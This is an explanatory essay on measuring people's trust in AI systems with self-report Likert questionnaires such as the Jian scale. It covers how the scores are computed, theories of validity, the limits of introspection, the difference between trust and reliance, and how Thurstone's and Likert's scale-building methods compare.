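# Measuring trust in AI with self-report Likert questionnaires: the case for it and the evidence on validity

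## What a trust questionnaire is and how its score is made

A trust questionnaire for artificial intelligence (AI) is a list of statements about an AI system, such as "I am confident in the AI", each with a graded scale. People mark how far each statement applies, and researchers turn the marks into numbers and use each person's average as a measure of how much that person trusts the system. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, date the wide use of questionnaires about trust between people to the 1970s and 1980s. Research on trust in computers and automated machinery followed as personal computers spread. Researchers now give such questionnaires to people who use or watch chatbots, automated vehicles, medical software and robots.

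### Twelve answers and one number

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, gave the most common of these questionnaires to 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, and filled in the questionnaire after each. The chatbot answered simple questions correctly for some participants (it said a mouse is smaller than an elephant) and incorrectly for others (it said 50 is bigger than 5000 and the sky is brown).

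The questionnaire has 12 statements, or items. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems in general, and Scharowski and colleagues changed only the word "system" to "AI". It has several names, including TPA, TIAS and the trust checklist, but "the Jian scale" is the simplest.

For each item the participant picks a number from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven items are favourable to the AI, for instance "The AI is dependable" and "I can trust the AI". Five are unfavourable, for instance "The AI is deceptive" and "I am wary of the AI". *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* give the full wording and mark the five unfavourable items for reversal. Reversal is necessary because a 6 for "dependable" and a 6 for "deceptive" point in opposite directions. The scorer subtracts each unfavourable answer from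 8, so that 1 becomes 7, 2 becomes 6, and 4 stays 4. (The 8 is the lowest option plus the highest. On a five-point scale it would be 6.)

Here is the sheet of an invented viewer who has just watched the accurate chatbot:

| Item, shortened | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| Underhanded | 1 | 7 |
| Suspicious of it | 3 | 5 |
| Wary of it | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful outcome | 2 | 6 |
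| Confident in it | 5 | 5 |
| Provides security | 4 | 4 |
| Has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| Dependable | 5 | 5 |
| Reliable | 5 | 5 |
| Can trust it | 5 | 5 |
| Familiar with it | 3 | 3 |
| **Sum** | | **59** |

The score is 59 / 12 = 4.92. In general, if F is the sum of the seven favourable answers and U the sum of the five unfavourable ones, the score is (F + 40 − U) / 12, which lies between 1 and 7. Without the reversal, the same answers would average 43 / 12 = 3.58, below the midpoint of 4 instead of above it. Every item has the same weight, so a point on "I am familiar with the AI" moves the score as much as a point on "I can trust the AI".

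The average also discards the pattern of the answers. Suppose a viewer marks 1 on every item because the video gave no reason for trust or suspicion. The score is (7 + 40 − 5) / 12 = 3.5. Another viewer, who is fairly confident but also rather suspicious, marks 4 on all the favourable items, 5 on four of the unfavourable ones and 6 on the last. That viewer also scores 3.5. Scharowski and colleagues object to the single score partly because it cannot distinguish distrust from lack of knowledge. They advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust, with the distrust items unreversed (4.43 and 2.40 for the viewer in the table), though researchers need statistical tests to determine whether the items form one score or two.

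People who watched the accurate chatbot scored 4.57 on the trust average and 2.31 on the distrust average, while those who watched the inaccurate chatbot scored 2.00 and 4.81. These convert to single scores of roughly 5.0 for the accurate chatbot and 2.5 for the inaccurate one, so the answers clearly depend on something in the videos.

### What the number is supposed to stand for

Trust is what psychologists call a construct, an unobservable attribute used in a theory to explain what people say and do. Most researchers treat it as an attitude, a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. A Likert scale is a set of items whose graded answers the researcher sums or averages into one score for such an attitude. The "dependable" item, which the viewer rated 5, is only a Likert-type item when taken alone.

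Psychologists judge these scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is how free a score is from random error. If the viewer answered the same questionnaire again an hour later, with the same opinion of the chatbot, a reliable score would again be close to 4.92. (The item "The AI is reliable" uses the word in its everyday sense to describe the AI, not the score.) Validity is whether the score supports the interpretation researchers give it, here that it reflects trust. A score can be reliable without being a valid measure of trust. For example, the viewer might give the same fairly high marks every time simply because the chatbot was polite.

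To judge whether a questionnaire measures trust, we need a definition of trust. The most common one in AI research comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on automation, which defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. However, many studies don't use this definition or any other. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) surveyed 83 papers with experiments from 2005 to January 2021. Only 22 of them defined trust, and 10 of those used Lee and See's definition.

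Lee and See built on a 1995 article about trust inside organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other party. This definition is still widely used. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues reviewed 45 questionnaire studies from before December 2023. Thirteen started from this definition, and another 13 stated no clear definition.

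The 1995 article also sets trust inside a larger process, which Kohn and colleagues break into six parts:

- The trusting person forms a view of the other party's ability (skills), benevolence (good intentions towards the person) and integrity (adherence to principles the person accepts).
- The person's general propensity to trust affects how far that view turns into trust.
- Trust is the resulting willingness to take a risk.
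- The person perceives some level of risk in the situation.
- The person may then actually take the risk.
- The outcome feeds back into later judgements.

Only one of the six parts is trust itself. Benevolence and integrity are awkward to apply to machines, and Lee and See replaced the three qualities with performance (how well the automation does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it).

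Both definitions require that the person have something to lose, which is a problem for questionnaires given when little is at stake. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. This objection seems to apply to the accurate chatbot, because its viewers rated the scene's riskiness at about 8 on a scale from 0 to 100 and none of them depended on its answers. Vereschak and colleagues would call an attitude without vulnerability "confidence" rather than trust.

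Readers cannot tell from a trust score whether the task involved risk, so they have to check the task description. Viewers rated the risk at 89 when the automated vehicle seemed not to slow for a pedestrian and at 46 when the chatbot gave wrong answers, yet average trust was almost the same, at 2.06 for the vehicle and 2.00 for the chatbot.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is the behaviour of following or using what the AI advises or does. Lee and See, quoted in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), call it "a discrete process of engaging or disengaging". Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient who may trust a doctor's proposed treatment but not follow it for lack of money, or follow it without trusting it because there is no other option. Treating a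 log of who followed the advice as a record of trust would misclassify the patient in both cases.

An AI's trustworthiness is the set of properties that would make trust in it justified. Perceived trustworthiness is what a person believes about those properties, and that belief can be wrong. A person can also believe an AI is trustworthy without trusting it, just as a patient may be impressed by a doctor's diplomas and still be unwilling to undergo the treatment. Vereschak and colleagues therefore advise against using perceived trustworthiness as a stand-in for trust.

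The Jian scale mixes statements of the person's own stance, such as "I can trust the AI," with beliefs about the AI, such as "The AI is reliable" and "The AI has integrity." Kohn and colleagues point out that some of its items map closely onto ability, integrity and benevolence, which come before trust in the 1995 model. Averaging the two kinds of item together may do little harm if people who hold these beliefs usually also trust the AI. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim, and a score made this way depends on it.

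### Why a higher score is not always better

A person's trust in a system should match how trustworthy the system is, so a higher trust score isn't always better, as it would be for a satisfaction score. For a chatbot that ranks 50 above 5000, a low score is the good result. Lee and See called this match calibration. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on a system that will fail them, and too little leads to disuse, where they don't use a good system.

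Jacovi and colleagues add a condition about causes. They call trust warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks professional. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user's trust may happen to fit the model's quality. But if somebody secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much. The trust was therefore unwarranted even before the model got worse. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy. Likewise, distrust is warranted if the AI's lack of trustworthiness causes it.

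They describe a test based on this, in which researchers measure trust, change the model's real quality, and measure trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. The chatbot videos come close to such a test. Average trust was 4.57 among viewers who saw right answers and 2.00 among those who saw wrong ones. But these were different groups, so the comparison cannot show how any one person's trust would have changed. The errors were also ones that anybody could spot. People often consult an AI about things they cannot check, and in those cases a fall in quality may not change the scores.

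Administering the Jian scale once gives none of this information. Judging whether a score of 4.92 is too high, too low or about right requires separate evidence of how well the AI performs. Even then, there is no agreed way to convert, say, 90% accuracy into a point on a seven-point scale.

### How common the practice is

Most studies of trust in AI measure it by questionnaire, though the exact share depends on which studies a reviewer counts. The highest estimate is 89% of publications, which Scharowski and colleagues attribute to *Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, a review by Ueno, Sawa and colleagues (2022). That review also found most of the work "under-theorized and under-reported". In Vereschak and colleagues' survey, 56 of the 66 papers that measured trust quantitatively (about 85%) used questionnaires, 32 of them with several items and 24 with a single question.

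A more recent review, *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), covers research on eerily humanlike robots and virtual characters. It found 46 studies that measured trust only by self-report and 7 that also recorded participants' decisions or actions. Five of those seven used hypothetical scenarios or static pictures of the agent rather than a real interaction. The main exception to this reliance on self-report is research on whether trust is appropriate, where *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* found that 70% of experiments were behavioural.

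Researchers write many of these questionnaires themselves. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that 16 of 23 studies used surveys, and that in 12 of those 16 the researchers had written all the questions. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that 26.5% of studies of robots used custom questions and 20.6% used validated instruments.

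Researchers who use an existing questionnaire often change it. Vereschak and colleagues found such changes in 19 of the 32 papers with multi-item questionnaires (59.4%), or a little under a quarter of all 83 papers. Other authors have overstated this finding as "more than half of all publications". Researchers dropped items in eight papers, changed words in four, and did not report what they had changed in eight. None of the changes were validated. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers only the Jian scale, likewise warns that alterations can easily undermine a validated measure.

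Researchers still reword the scale's items to name a new object of trust. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people judge whether an AI's answers are true, used a three-item short form of the Jian scale with the wording "the AI tool". It then used the same short form to measure trust in the supporting information shown beside the answers, with items such as "I could trust the supporting information". Lee and See's definition of trust concerns an agent that helps a person reach a goal, and it is not obvious that a passage of text is such an agent, even though the reworded item reads naturally.

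The arithmetic works regardless: any set of statements with numbered answers has an average. When may researchers call that average a measurement of trust?

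## Why trust is treated as something to ask people about

The usual case for calling a questionnaire average a measurement of trust starts from the definition of trust as an attitude. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, make this case for explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. With one unstated step filled in (the fourth), their premises are:

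1. Trust is an attitude.
2. Nobody can observe an attitude.
3. Researchers therefore have to infer it from people's responses.
4. People's own reports are the most direct responses available.

If all of this holds, questionnaires are a suitable way to measure trust. Scharowski and colleagues also conclude that behavioural measures capture reliance rather than trust. They put this more bluntly in the later study with the chatbot videos, writing that research that records only behaviour does "not genuinely measure trust".

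Two experiments that they discuss show why the distinction matters. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with predictions from an AI to help them. They defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the prediction, and found that explanations raised it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale. Revealing the algorithm's inner workings improved people's understanding but did not change their trust. A reader who takes both as results about trust will think the evidence on explanations is mixed. But one experiment counted actions and the other averaged ratings, so the results may not conflict at all. (The tasks and the explanations also differed, so the choice of measure is only one possible reason for the different results.)

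Scharowski and colleagues observe that researchers typically measure constructs with survey scales, but they don't defend the idea that self-reports are the most direct responses. The arguments behind this custom are much older.

### Where the argument comes from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a method for measuring attitudes in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928). He used "attitude" for everything a person feels and thinks about a topic, and "opinion" for a verbal expression of it. When a man says that his country was wrong to enter a war, the researcher is interested in the statement only as a sign of how the man feels about the war. Thurstone recalled in *L.L. Thurstone and Controversy* that the paper met "a storm of criticism" from people who assumed that attitudes were unmeasurable by definition.

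The paper itself already contained an answer to them. No single number describes a table, yet people measure tables all the time, because the context tells them whether height or cost is at issue. Likewise, a researcher has to pick one aspect of an attitude on which people can have more or less, and discard opinions that don't bear on it. Thurstone's example is the prohibition of alcohol. If the aspect is how far the law should restrict drinking, the opinion that prohibition has increased smoking is about the right topic but no use for the measurement. The Jian scale has an item that may have the same fault. "I am familiar with the AI" is certainly about the AI, but a person can know a system well and trust it very little. (Whether attitudes are quantities in the way that heights are is a separate problem.)

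Thurstone explains inference by comparing it with physical measurement. Someone who wants to know a room's temperature reads a thermometer and treats the reading as an index of the temperature, knowing that it contains some error. Someone who wants to know the volume of a glass paperweight can calculate it from the dimensions or measure how much water the paperweight displaces. The two results may differ slightly, and neither is the volume itself. We accept a particular value because several indices roughly agree.

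This supports the first three premises, but not the claim that behaviour measures something other than the attitude. Thurstone treats both opinions and overt acts as fallible indices of attitude. People may lie or soften their views out of courtesy, but he argues that this does not make actions a safer guide than words, because actions mislead too. For example, a politician may be hospitable to somebody he dislikes and tell the truth only to a close friend. Thurstone chooses to work with opinions, and warns that he does not promise to predict what people will do.

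*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) did much to establish the present use of the term "construct". Psychologists had often validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome they accepted as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with attributes for which no outcome is an adequate standard. One of their examples is Thurstone and Chave's scale of attitudes to the church, on which church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. If the two groups had scored alike, there would have been serious reason to doubt the scale. But attendance was not the criterion, because the scale was meant to measure more than attendance. A near-perfect match between scores and attendance would also have been suspicious, since some people go to church without enthusiasm and some believers stay at home.

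Reliance on an AI is a behavior related to trust, roughly as churchgoing is a behavior related to attitudes to the church. A trust questionnaire would be hard to defend if people who followed an AI's advice never scored higher than people who ignored it, even when both had a free choice. But if its scores matched reliance perfectly, it would probably be measuring use of the AI rather than trust.

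Without a criterion, researchers have to rely on what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A small network for trust might include the laws that visible errors lower trust, that trust makes reliance more likely, and that workload affects reliance at any level of trust. If scores match these predictions, researchers gain confidence in both the questionnaire and the theory. If the predictions keep failing, researchers have to give up the claim that the questionnaire measures the construct, at least as they have described it.

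Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the process with an invented test of proneness to anxiety. Scores on the test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could therefore be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which counts against the ambition explanation. Sweat, other people's judgements and answers to questions all count as evidence for the same construct, even though anxiety is a feeling.

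### What follows from calling trust an attitude

The premise that trust is an attitude is a definition, and other researchers define trust differently. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that psychologists most commonly understand trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. This willingness is still a state of mind, so researchers could still measure it with questionnaires, but they should use different items. "I would let the AI decide without checking its answer" comes much closer to a willingness to be vulnerable than "The AI is reliable", which describes the machine.

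Experimental economists often measure trust through behaviour in a game. One player receives some money and may send part of it to a second player, who then decides how much to return. The amount sent measures the first player's trust. Some researchers have put an AI in the second player's place, though Everett and colleagues point out that an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does. If trust is defined as the act of sending money, or as the percentage of an AI's predictions that a person accepts, then recording that behaviour measures trust directly, and a questionnaire measures something else.

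Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this kind of dispute. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assaults on other people, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it doesn't. More data can't settle the disagreement, because the two psychologists are asking about different constructs. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require anyone who proposes a test to state the theory behind it clearly enough for others to accept or reject that theory. Many trust studies don't meet this requirement because they don't define trust.

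There are good reasons to define trust as an attitude rather than as reliance. If trust were the same as reliance, the claim that people rely on AI systems they trust would be true by definition, and nobody could test it. A patient who follows a treatment only because there is no alternative would also count as trusting the doctor. Scharowski and colleagues add that self-confidence and the risks of the task affect whether people rely on a system.

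However, these reasons show only that reliance is not identical to trust, and it could still be evidence of trust. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is not identical to temperature either, but it measures temperature well. Circling a 5 on a questionnaire is also behaviour, not trust itself. Whether reliance or self-report is the better index of trust depends on the circumstances. Reliance is a poor index when people have no choice or are too busy to check the AI's work. It may be a good one when they can freely choose between the AI and an equally convenient alternative and have something to lose. How closely reported trust and reliance correlate in practice is an empirical question.

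The contrast between hidden trust and visible reliance is also less sharp than it looks. If the AI labels a hotel review as fake and the user does the same, an observer sees agreement, but the user may have spotted the fake unaided. One way to deal with this is a measure called weight of advice, which requires an estimate from the person both before and after the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

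Suppose somebody values a house at $200,000, learns that the AI's figure is $300,000, and settles on $250,000. The weight of advice is 50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5, because the person moved halfway to the AI's figure. The researcher still has to assume that the advice caused the change. Researchers therefore infer reliance as well as trust, although inferring reliance usually takes fewer steps.

A sceptic could avoid the difficulty by giving up on constructs and reporting only that answers to 12 items predict some outcome, with no claim about an attitude behind them. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a proposal of this kind and object that it is of little help in new situations. For example, a hospital may want to know whether nurses will accept an AI that nobody has studied. It can't infer this from past correlations between a set of answers and the use of some other program unless it has some idea of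 what the answers reflect.

### How well people can report their own trust

Treating people's own reports as the most direct responses available assumes that people have some access to their own attitudes. The best-known challenge to this assumption is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviews earlier experiments, and reports several new ones, in which people explained their own judgements.

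In one of these, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

Another experiment is closer to rating an AI. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was cold and rigid. Most students who saw the warm version rated his accent, appearance and mannerisms as attractive, while most who saw the cold version rated them as irritating. How much they liked the teacher had evidently influenced these ratings. But students who saw the cold version thought that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

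Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that measured the accuracy of such explanations. Participants read a job application in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview. They rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Their estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects for ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. People who had not read the application, and only guessed how such details would affect someone, gave much the same estimates. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by applying common beliefs about what influences people, and that these explanations are accurate when the beliefs are correct.

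The conclusion is disputed. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that the new experiments were open to demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to give the answers they think the experimenter wants. It also argues that agreement with an outsider does not show that the participant lacked inside knowledge, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position for fear of looking foolish.

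Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, their main finding is about people's reports of why they think or act as they do, and most trust items don't require such reports. A person who rates "I can trust the AI" reports a present attitude, not its causes. Nisbett and Wilson accept this distinction. They grant that people know things about their own emotions, evaluations and plans that observers don't, or at least know them better. Their results cast much more doubt on answers to questions such as "Did the explanation make you trust the AI more?". A researcher who wants to know whether explanations raise trust can instead give them to only some users and compare the two groups' ratings.

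The experiment with the teacher remains a problem for items about specific qualities. A person may rate a chatbot as more dependable because they like its manner, yet sincerely believe they based the rating on its answers. The average would then partly reflect general liking, and asking people why they gave their ratings would not reveal this.

The review also covers people's reports of their evaluations themselves. In an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, people took a series of painful electric shocks and then agreed to a second series. Some heard a good reason for continuing and others a weak one. Those who heard the weak reason learned better during the second series and reacted less to it, as measured by the electrical conductance of their skin. The experimenters thought these people had justified their choice to themselves by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. But they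 did not report significantly less pain than the others. Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most of the comparable studies they reviewed, with groups differing in behaviour or physiology but not in verbal reports.

The reports may still have been accurate. Researchers inferred the changed evaluation from skin conductance and learning, and something else may have changed those measures. The studies do show that different measures of a supposed attitude can give conflicting results, which leaves researchers with no obvious way to tell which measure is wrong.

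So the claim that self-reports are the most direct evidence is defensible in a modest form. People have information about their own attitudes that nobody else has, but they may misread it or not disclose it. Thurstone limited his method to situations in which researchers can reasonably expect the truth. His example of an unsuitable situation was a church school questioning its own pupils about the church. A modern equivalent might be a company asking its employees whether they trust the AI system it has just bought.

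### Attitudes that form when somebody asks

People cannot report an attitude they have not yet formed. In a survey that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, interviewers asked Americans whether they agreed with repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third of the respondents gave an opinion when the question did not offer them an easy way to say they had none.

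Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment with a similar implication, in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards the position they had argued for, as usually happens in such studies. When asked what their attitude had been a week earlier, before the essay, these students gave their new attitude, while a control group recalled its earlier views accurately. The students seem to have inferred an answer from what was in their minds at the time, including the essay, and mistaken it for a view they had always held.

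Many participants in studies of trust in AI first encounter the system during the study. Someone who has watched a short video of an unfamiliar chatbot may not have considered whether to trust it until they read the item "I can trust the AI". Their answer may still be sincere and sensible, since people can form a judgement from what they have just seen. But the researcher cannot assume that the person already held that judgement during the video or that it would have guided their behaviour. A judgement formed in response to a question is also more likely than a settled attitude to depend on the wording and order of the questions.

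The problem is smaller for people who have used a system at work for a year, because they have had many occasions to form a view. In either case an explicit "no opinion" option helps, because otherwise a person without an attitude has to pick a number, which the scorer averages with the rest. Bem and McConnell's result is also a reason not to ask people to remember how much they used to trust a system. Researchers who want to study change should ask people about their current trust at both times.

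### What would make the score valid

The case for questionnaires so far is that people's answers reflect their attitudes reasonably well. There are two influential accounts of what else a researcher must show before calling a score valid.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. By this standard, a trust questionnaire is valid if people differ in how much they trust the AI and those differences cause the differences in their scores.

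The word "cause" rules out some questionnaires that would otherwise look good. Suppose that in a study of several chatbots, the accurate ones also happen to be the most polite, and that people trust chatbots more for being accurate and like them more for being polite. A questionnaire that measured only liking would produce scores that correlate strongly with trust, and it would confirm many of the predictions in a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl describe. But if a chatbot became more accurate without becoming more polite, trust would rise and the scores would not, so the questionnaire would not be a valid measure of trust, however strong the correlation.

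Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to examine the process by which an attribute affects the scores, instead of its relations with other attributes. The chatbot videos show why this is difficult. Wrong answers clearly lowered the ratings, but a viewer could give "The AI is reliable" a low rating simply to describe what happened in the video, without distrusting the AI. The difference between the groups is compatible with either distrust or simple description.

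Borsboom and colleagues most directly oppose the account in Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, which treats validity as a judgement about how far evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) explains that validity is a property of the instrument for Borsboom and colleagues and a property of inferences for Messick. On Messick's view, it makes little sense to call the Jian scale valid or invalid in general. Its scores may give good support to the claim that viewers of the inaccurate chatbot thought worse of it than viewers of the accurate one did of theirs, but almost no support to a decision to let nurses use a diagnostic program without supervision.

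Messick identifies two main ways an interpretation can fail. First, the test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct. A trust questionnaire that asked only about accuracy would be too narrow if the definition of trust also covers the intentions of the AI's makers. Second, something unrelated to the construct may affect the scores, as when a history test uses such difficult language that weak readers fail it. Scores on a trust questionnaire could be affected by general liking or a habit of agreeing with any statement.

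The two accounts lead to different conclusions in two kinds of case. In the first, trust affects the scores slightly, while mood and politeness affect them a lot. The questionnaire measures trust badly, but it seems to pass the test of Borsboom and colleagues because differences in trust cause some of the differences in scores. Messick would judge the interpretation of the scores as measures of trust to be weakly supported. In the second, a new questionnaire reflects trust very well, but nobody has studied it yet. It already passes the test of Borsboom and colleagues, but Messick would say that this interpretation of its scores still lacks support.

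Readers of a trust study can't simply look up what caused the answers, so in practice they have to start with Messick's question about the evidence. Borsboom and colleagues make clear that the evidence should support the claim that differences in trust caused differences in the answers. A high correlation with another questionnaire, for example, is not enough if the two could both be recording the same general liking for the AI.

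### Whether anybody can trust an AI

A questionnaire can measure trust in AI only if such trust exists, and some philosophers, whom Everett and colleagues quote, say that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense". In their view, to trust someone is to expect a response from a being that can have good will towards you or recognise an obligation to you. A friend who breaks a promise betrays you, but a chair that collapses does not, because it had no attitude towards you. If an AI also has no motives or commitments, people can rely on it as they rely on a chair, but they cannot trust it.

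Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI systems as social agents even if the philosophers are right about what the systems are. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. Scharowski and colleagues mention a compromise in which "trust" is the appropriate word when a person attributes intentions to the AI, and "reliance" otherwise.

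If the philosophers are right, a questionnaire might still measure a real attitude that rests on a mistake. A psychologist could measure people's fear of ghosts without believing in ghosts, because the fear exists even though ghosts don't. Similarly, somebody may feel about a chatbot as they would about a loyal friend. That attitude would be misplaced, but it would exist and could cause differences in the answers, which is all that the condition of Borsboom and colleagues requires.

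The answers may instead express an expectation that the system will work. Items such as "The AI is dependable" fit this reading, and a person could agree with all of them while regarding the AI as a tool. The scores might then be a good measure of expected performance, and the philosophers would object only to calling it trust. Lee and See's definition is close to this, since an attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal does not obviously require the agent to have good will.

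One sample may include both kinds of respondent. "I can trust the AI" may mean "it cares about me" to one person and "it seldom breaks down" to another, yet both may circle 6. Items such as "The AI has integrity" are harder still, because someone who regards the AI as a tool has no obvious way to answer them. The study of natural phrases shows that people accept the sentence "I trust the AI", but they may mean different things by it.

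### What interviews and thinking aloud add

Treating trust as an attitude supports asking people about it, but does not require them to answer on a numbered scale. Scharowski and colleagues list interviews, open-ended questions and think-aloud protocols as other ways of measuring trust as something subjective. In a think-aloud protocol, participants say what they are thinking while they carry out a task.

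Interviews can reveal differences between respondents who give the same trust rating. When asked what they mean by trusting the chatbot, one person might talk about its honesty and another about how rarely it crashes. Interviews can also show that someone has no attitude yet, or has never used the system for anything that mattered.

Researchers can use thinking aloud to test a questionnaire as well as to replace it. Messick thinks that directly studying how people arrive at their answers may give the most illuminating evidence about what scores mean, and suggests asking people to think aloud during trials of a test. Cronbach and Meehl give an example from mathematics testing, where a low score no longer implies poor mathematics if students' errors turn out to come from misreading the questions. For a trust questionnaire, a researcher could ask 20 people to talk through the 12 items of the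 Jian scale. If half of them read "The AI provides security" as a statement about protection against hackers, the item doesn't measure what it was meant to, and the researcher couldn't learn why from any statistical analysis of the scores.

Interviewers who ask people why they trust a system are asking for the kind of explanation that Nisbett and Wilson found unreliable. It is safer to ask what a questionnaire item means to people, or what they are thinking at that moment, than what caused their attitude. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to report a judgement less accurately as time passes, which is a reason to collect comments during the task rather than afterwards.

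Interviews are also slow, and what people say in them is hard to compare. One user says that the system is "pretty solid, mostly", another that she would "use it but keep an eye on it". The researcher has to judge which of them trusts it more, and a second researcher may judge differently. With a rating scale, the respondents make the judgement instead, by turning their own attitude into a number.

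## How a Likert scale is built and what arithmetic its numbers allow

In the first attitude scales, Thurstone had respondents tick the statements they agreed with, and took the numbers from a separate group of judges who had already sorted the statements. In 1932 the psychologist Rensis Likert dropped the judges and had respondents give the numbers themselves. Most trust questionnaires now follow his method. It takes much less work, but it omits the sorting, which was meant to make the intervals between the numbers equal.

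### Thurstone's judges

To build a scale by Thurstone's method, a researcher collects 100 to 150 statements covering the full range of opinion on an issue and edits them down to 80 or 100. Two or three hundred judges then sort the statements into eleven piles, from most strongly for to most strongly against. Only the middle pile and the two end piles have labels, and the judges try to make the steps between piles seem even. They judge only how favourable or unfavourable an opinion each statement expresses, without giving their own opinions.

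A statement's scale value is its median position, the point below which half the judges place it. If the judges disagree widely about where it belongs, the statement is ambiguous and the researcher can discard it. The researcher then picks statements spaced fairly evenly along the range. Thurstone and Chave's finished scale of attitudes to the church had 45 statements, according to a passage reprinted in *Thurstone's Minimalist Maps*.

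A respondent's score is the average scale value of the statements they endorse. Suppose the judges put "This AI is useful for some things and useless for others" at 5.4 and "This AI is worth asking for a second opinion" at 6.8. A respondent who endorses only these two statements scores 6.1. A reader can interpret the 6.1 by looking at the statements the judges placed near it.

The sorting was meant to create a unit of measurement. If the method works, the difference between statements at 4 and 5 seems as large to most people as the difference between statements at 8 and 9. It works only if the judges' own opinions don't affect their sorting, and Thurstone proposed to check this by building the same scale twice, once with militarists as judges and once with pacifists. In *The Measurement of Attitude*, the book on the church scale, he and Chave admitted they were not sure the method was theoretically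 correct.

Thurstone also had rules for editing statements, two of which apply equally to trust questionnaires. One was to avoid double-barrelled statements, which make two claims at once. The other was to drop statements that people can accept as fact whatever their attitude. A pacifist may well agree that war stimulates invention, and a person who distrusts a chatbot may agree that it answers quickly.

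### What Likert changed

Likert asked respondents to rate each statement by choosing one of five options, from "strongly approve" through "undecided" to "strongly disapprove". He scored the options from 1 to 5 and added up the scores. He had first used a more elaborate method, which gave each option a value based on how many people chose it and assumed that attitudes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Thurstone had already rejected that assumption because he saw no reason why any group's opinions should be distributed that way. Totals from the two methods correlated at 0.99, so Likert recommended the simpler one.

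Likert still needed a way to find bad statements without judges, so he used the respondents' own answers. The researcher gives a trial version to a group, adds up each person's scores, and compares the highest scorers with the lowest on each item. If the high scorers average 4.5 on "The AI is dependable" and the low scorers average 1.8, the item separates the two groups and the researcher keeps it. If the averages on "I am familiar with the AI" are 3.4 and 3.2, the researcher drops the item because it barely separates them.

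This check has a weakness because it judges the items against a total computed from those same items. If most of the items in a trial questionnaire reflected liking for the AI, the check would keep them and might discard a good item about trust. Thurstone similarly warned that his own statistical check for irrelevant statements works only if most of the statements already belong to the attitude being measured.

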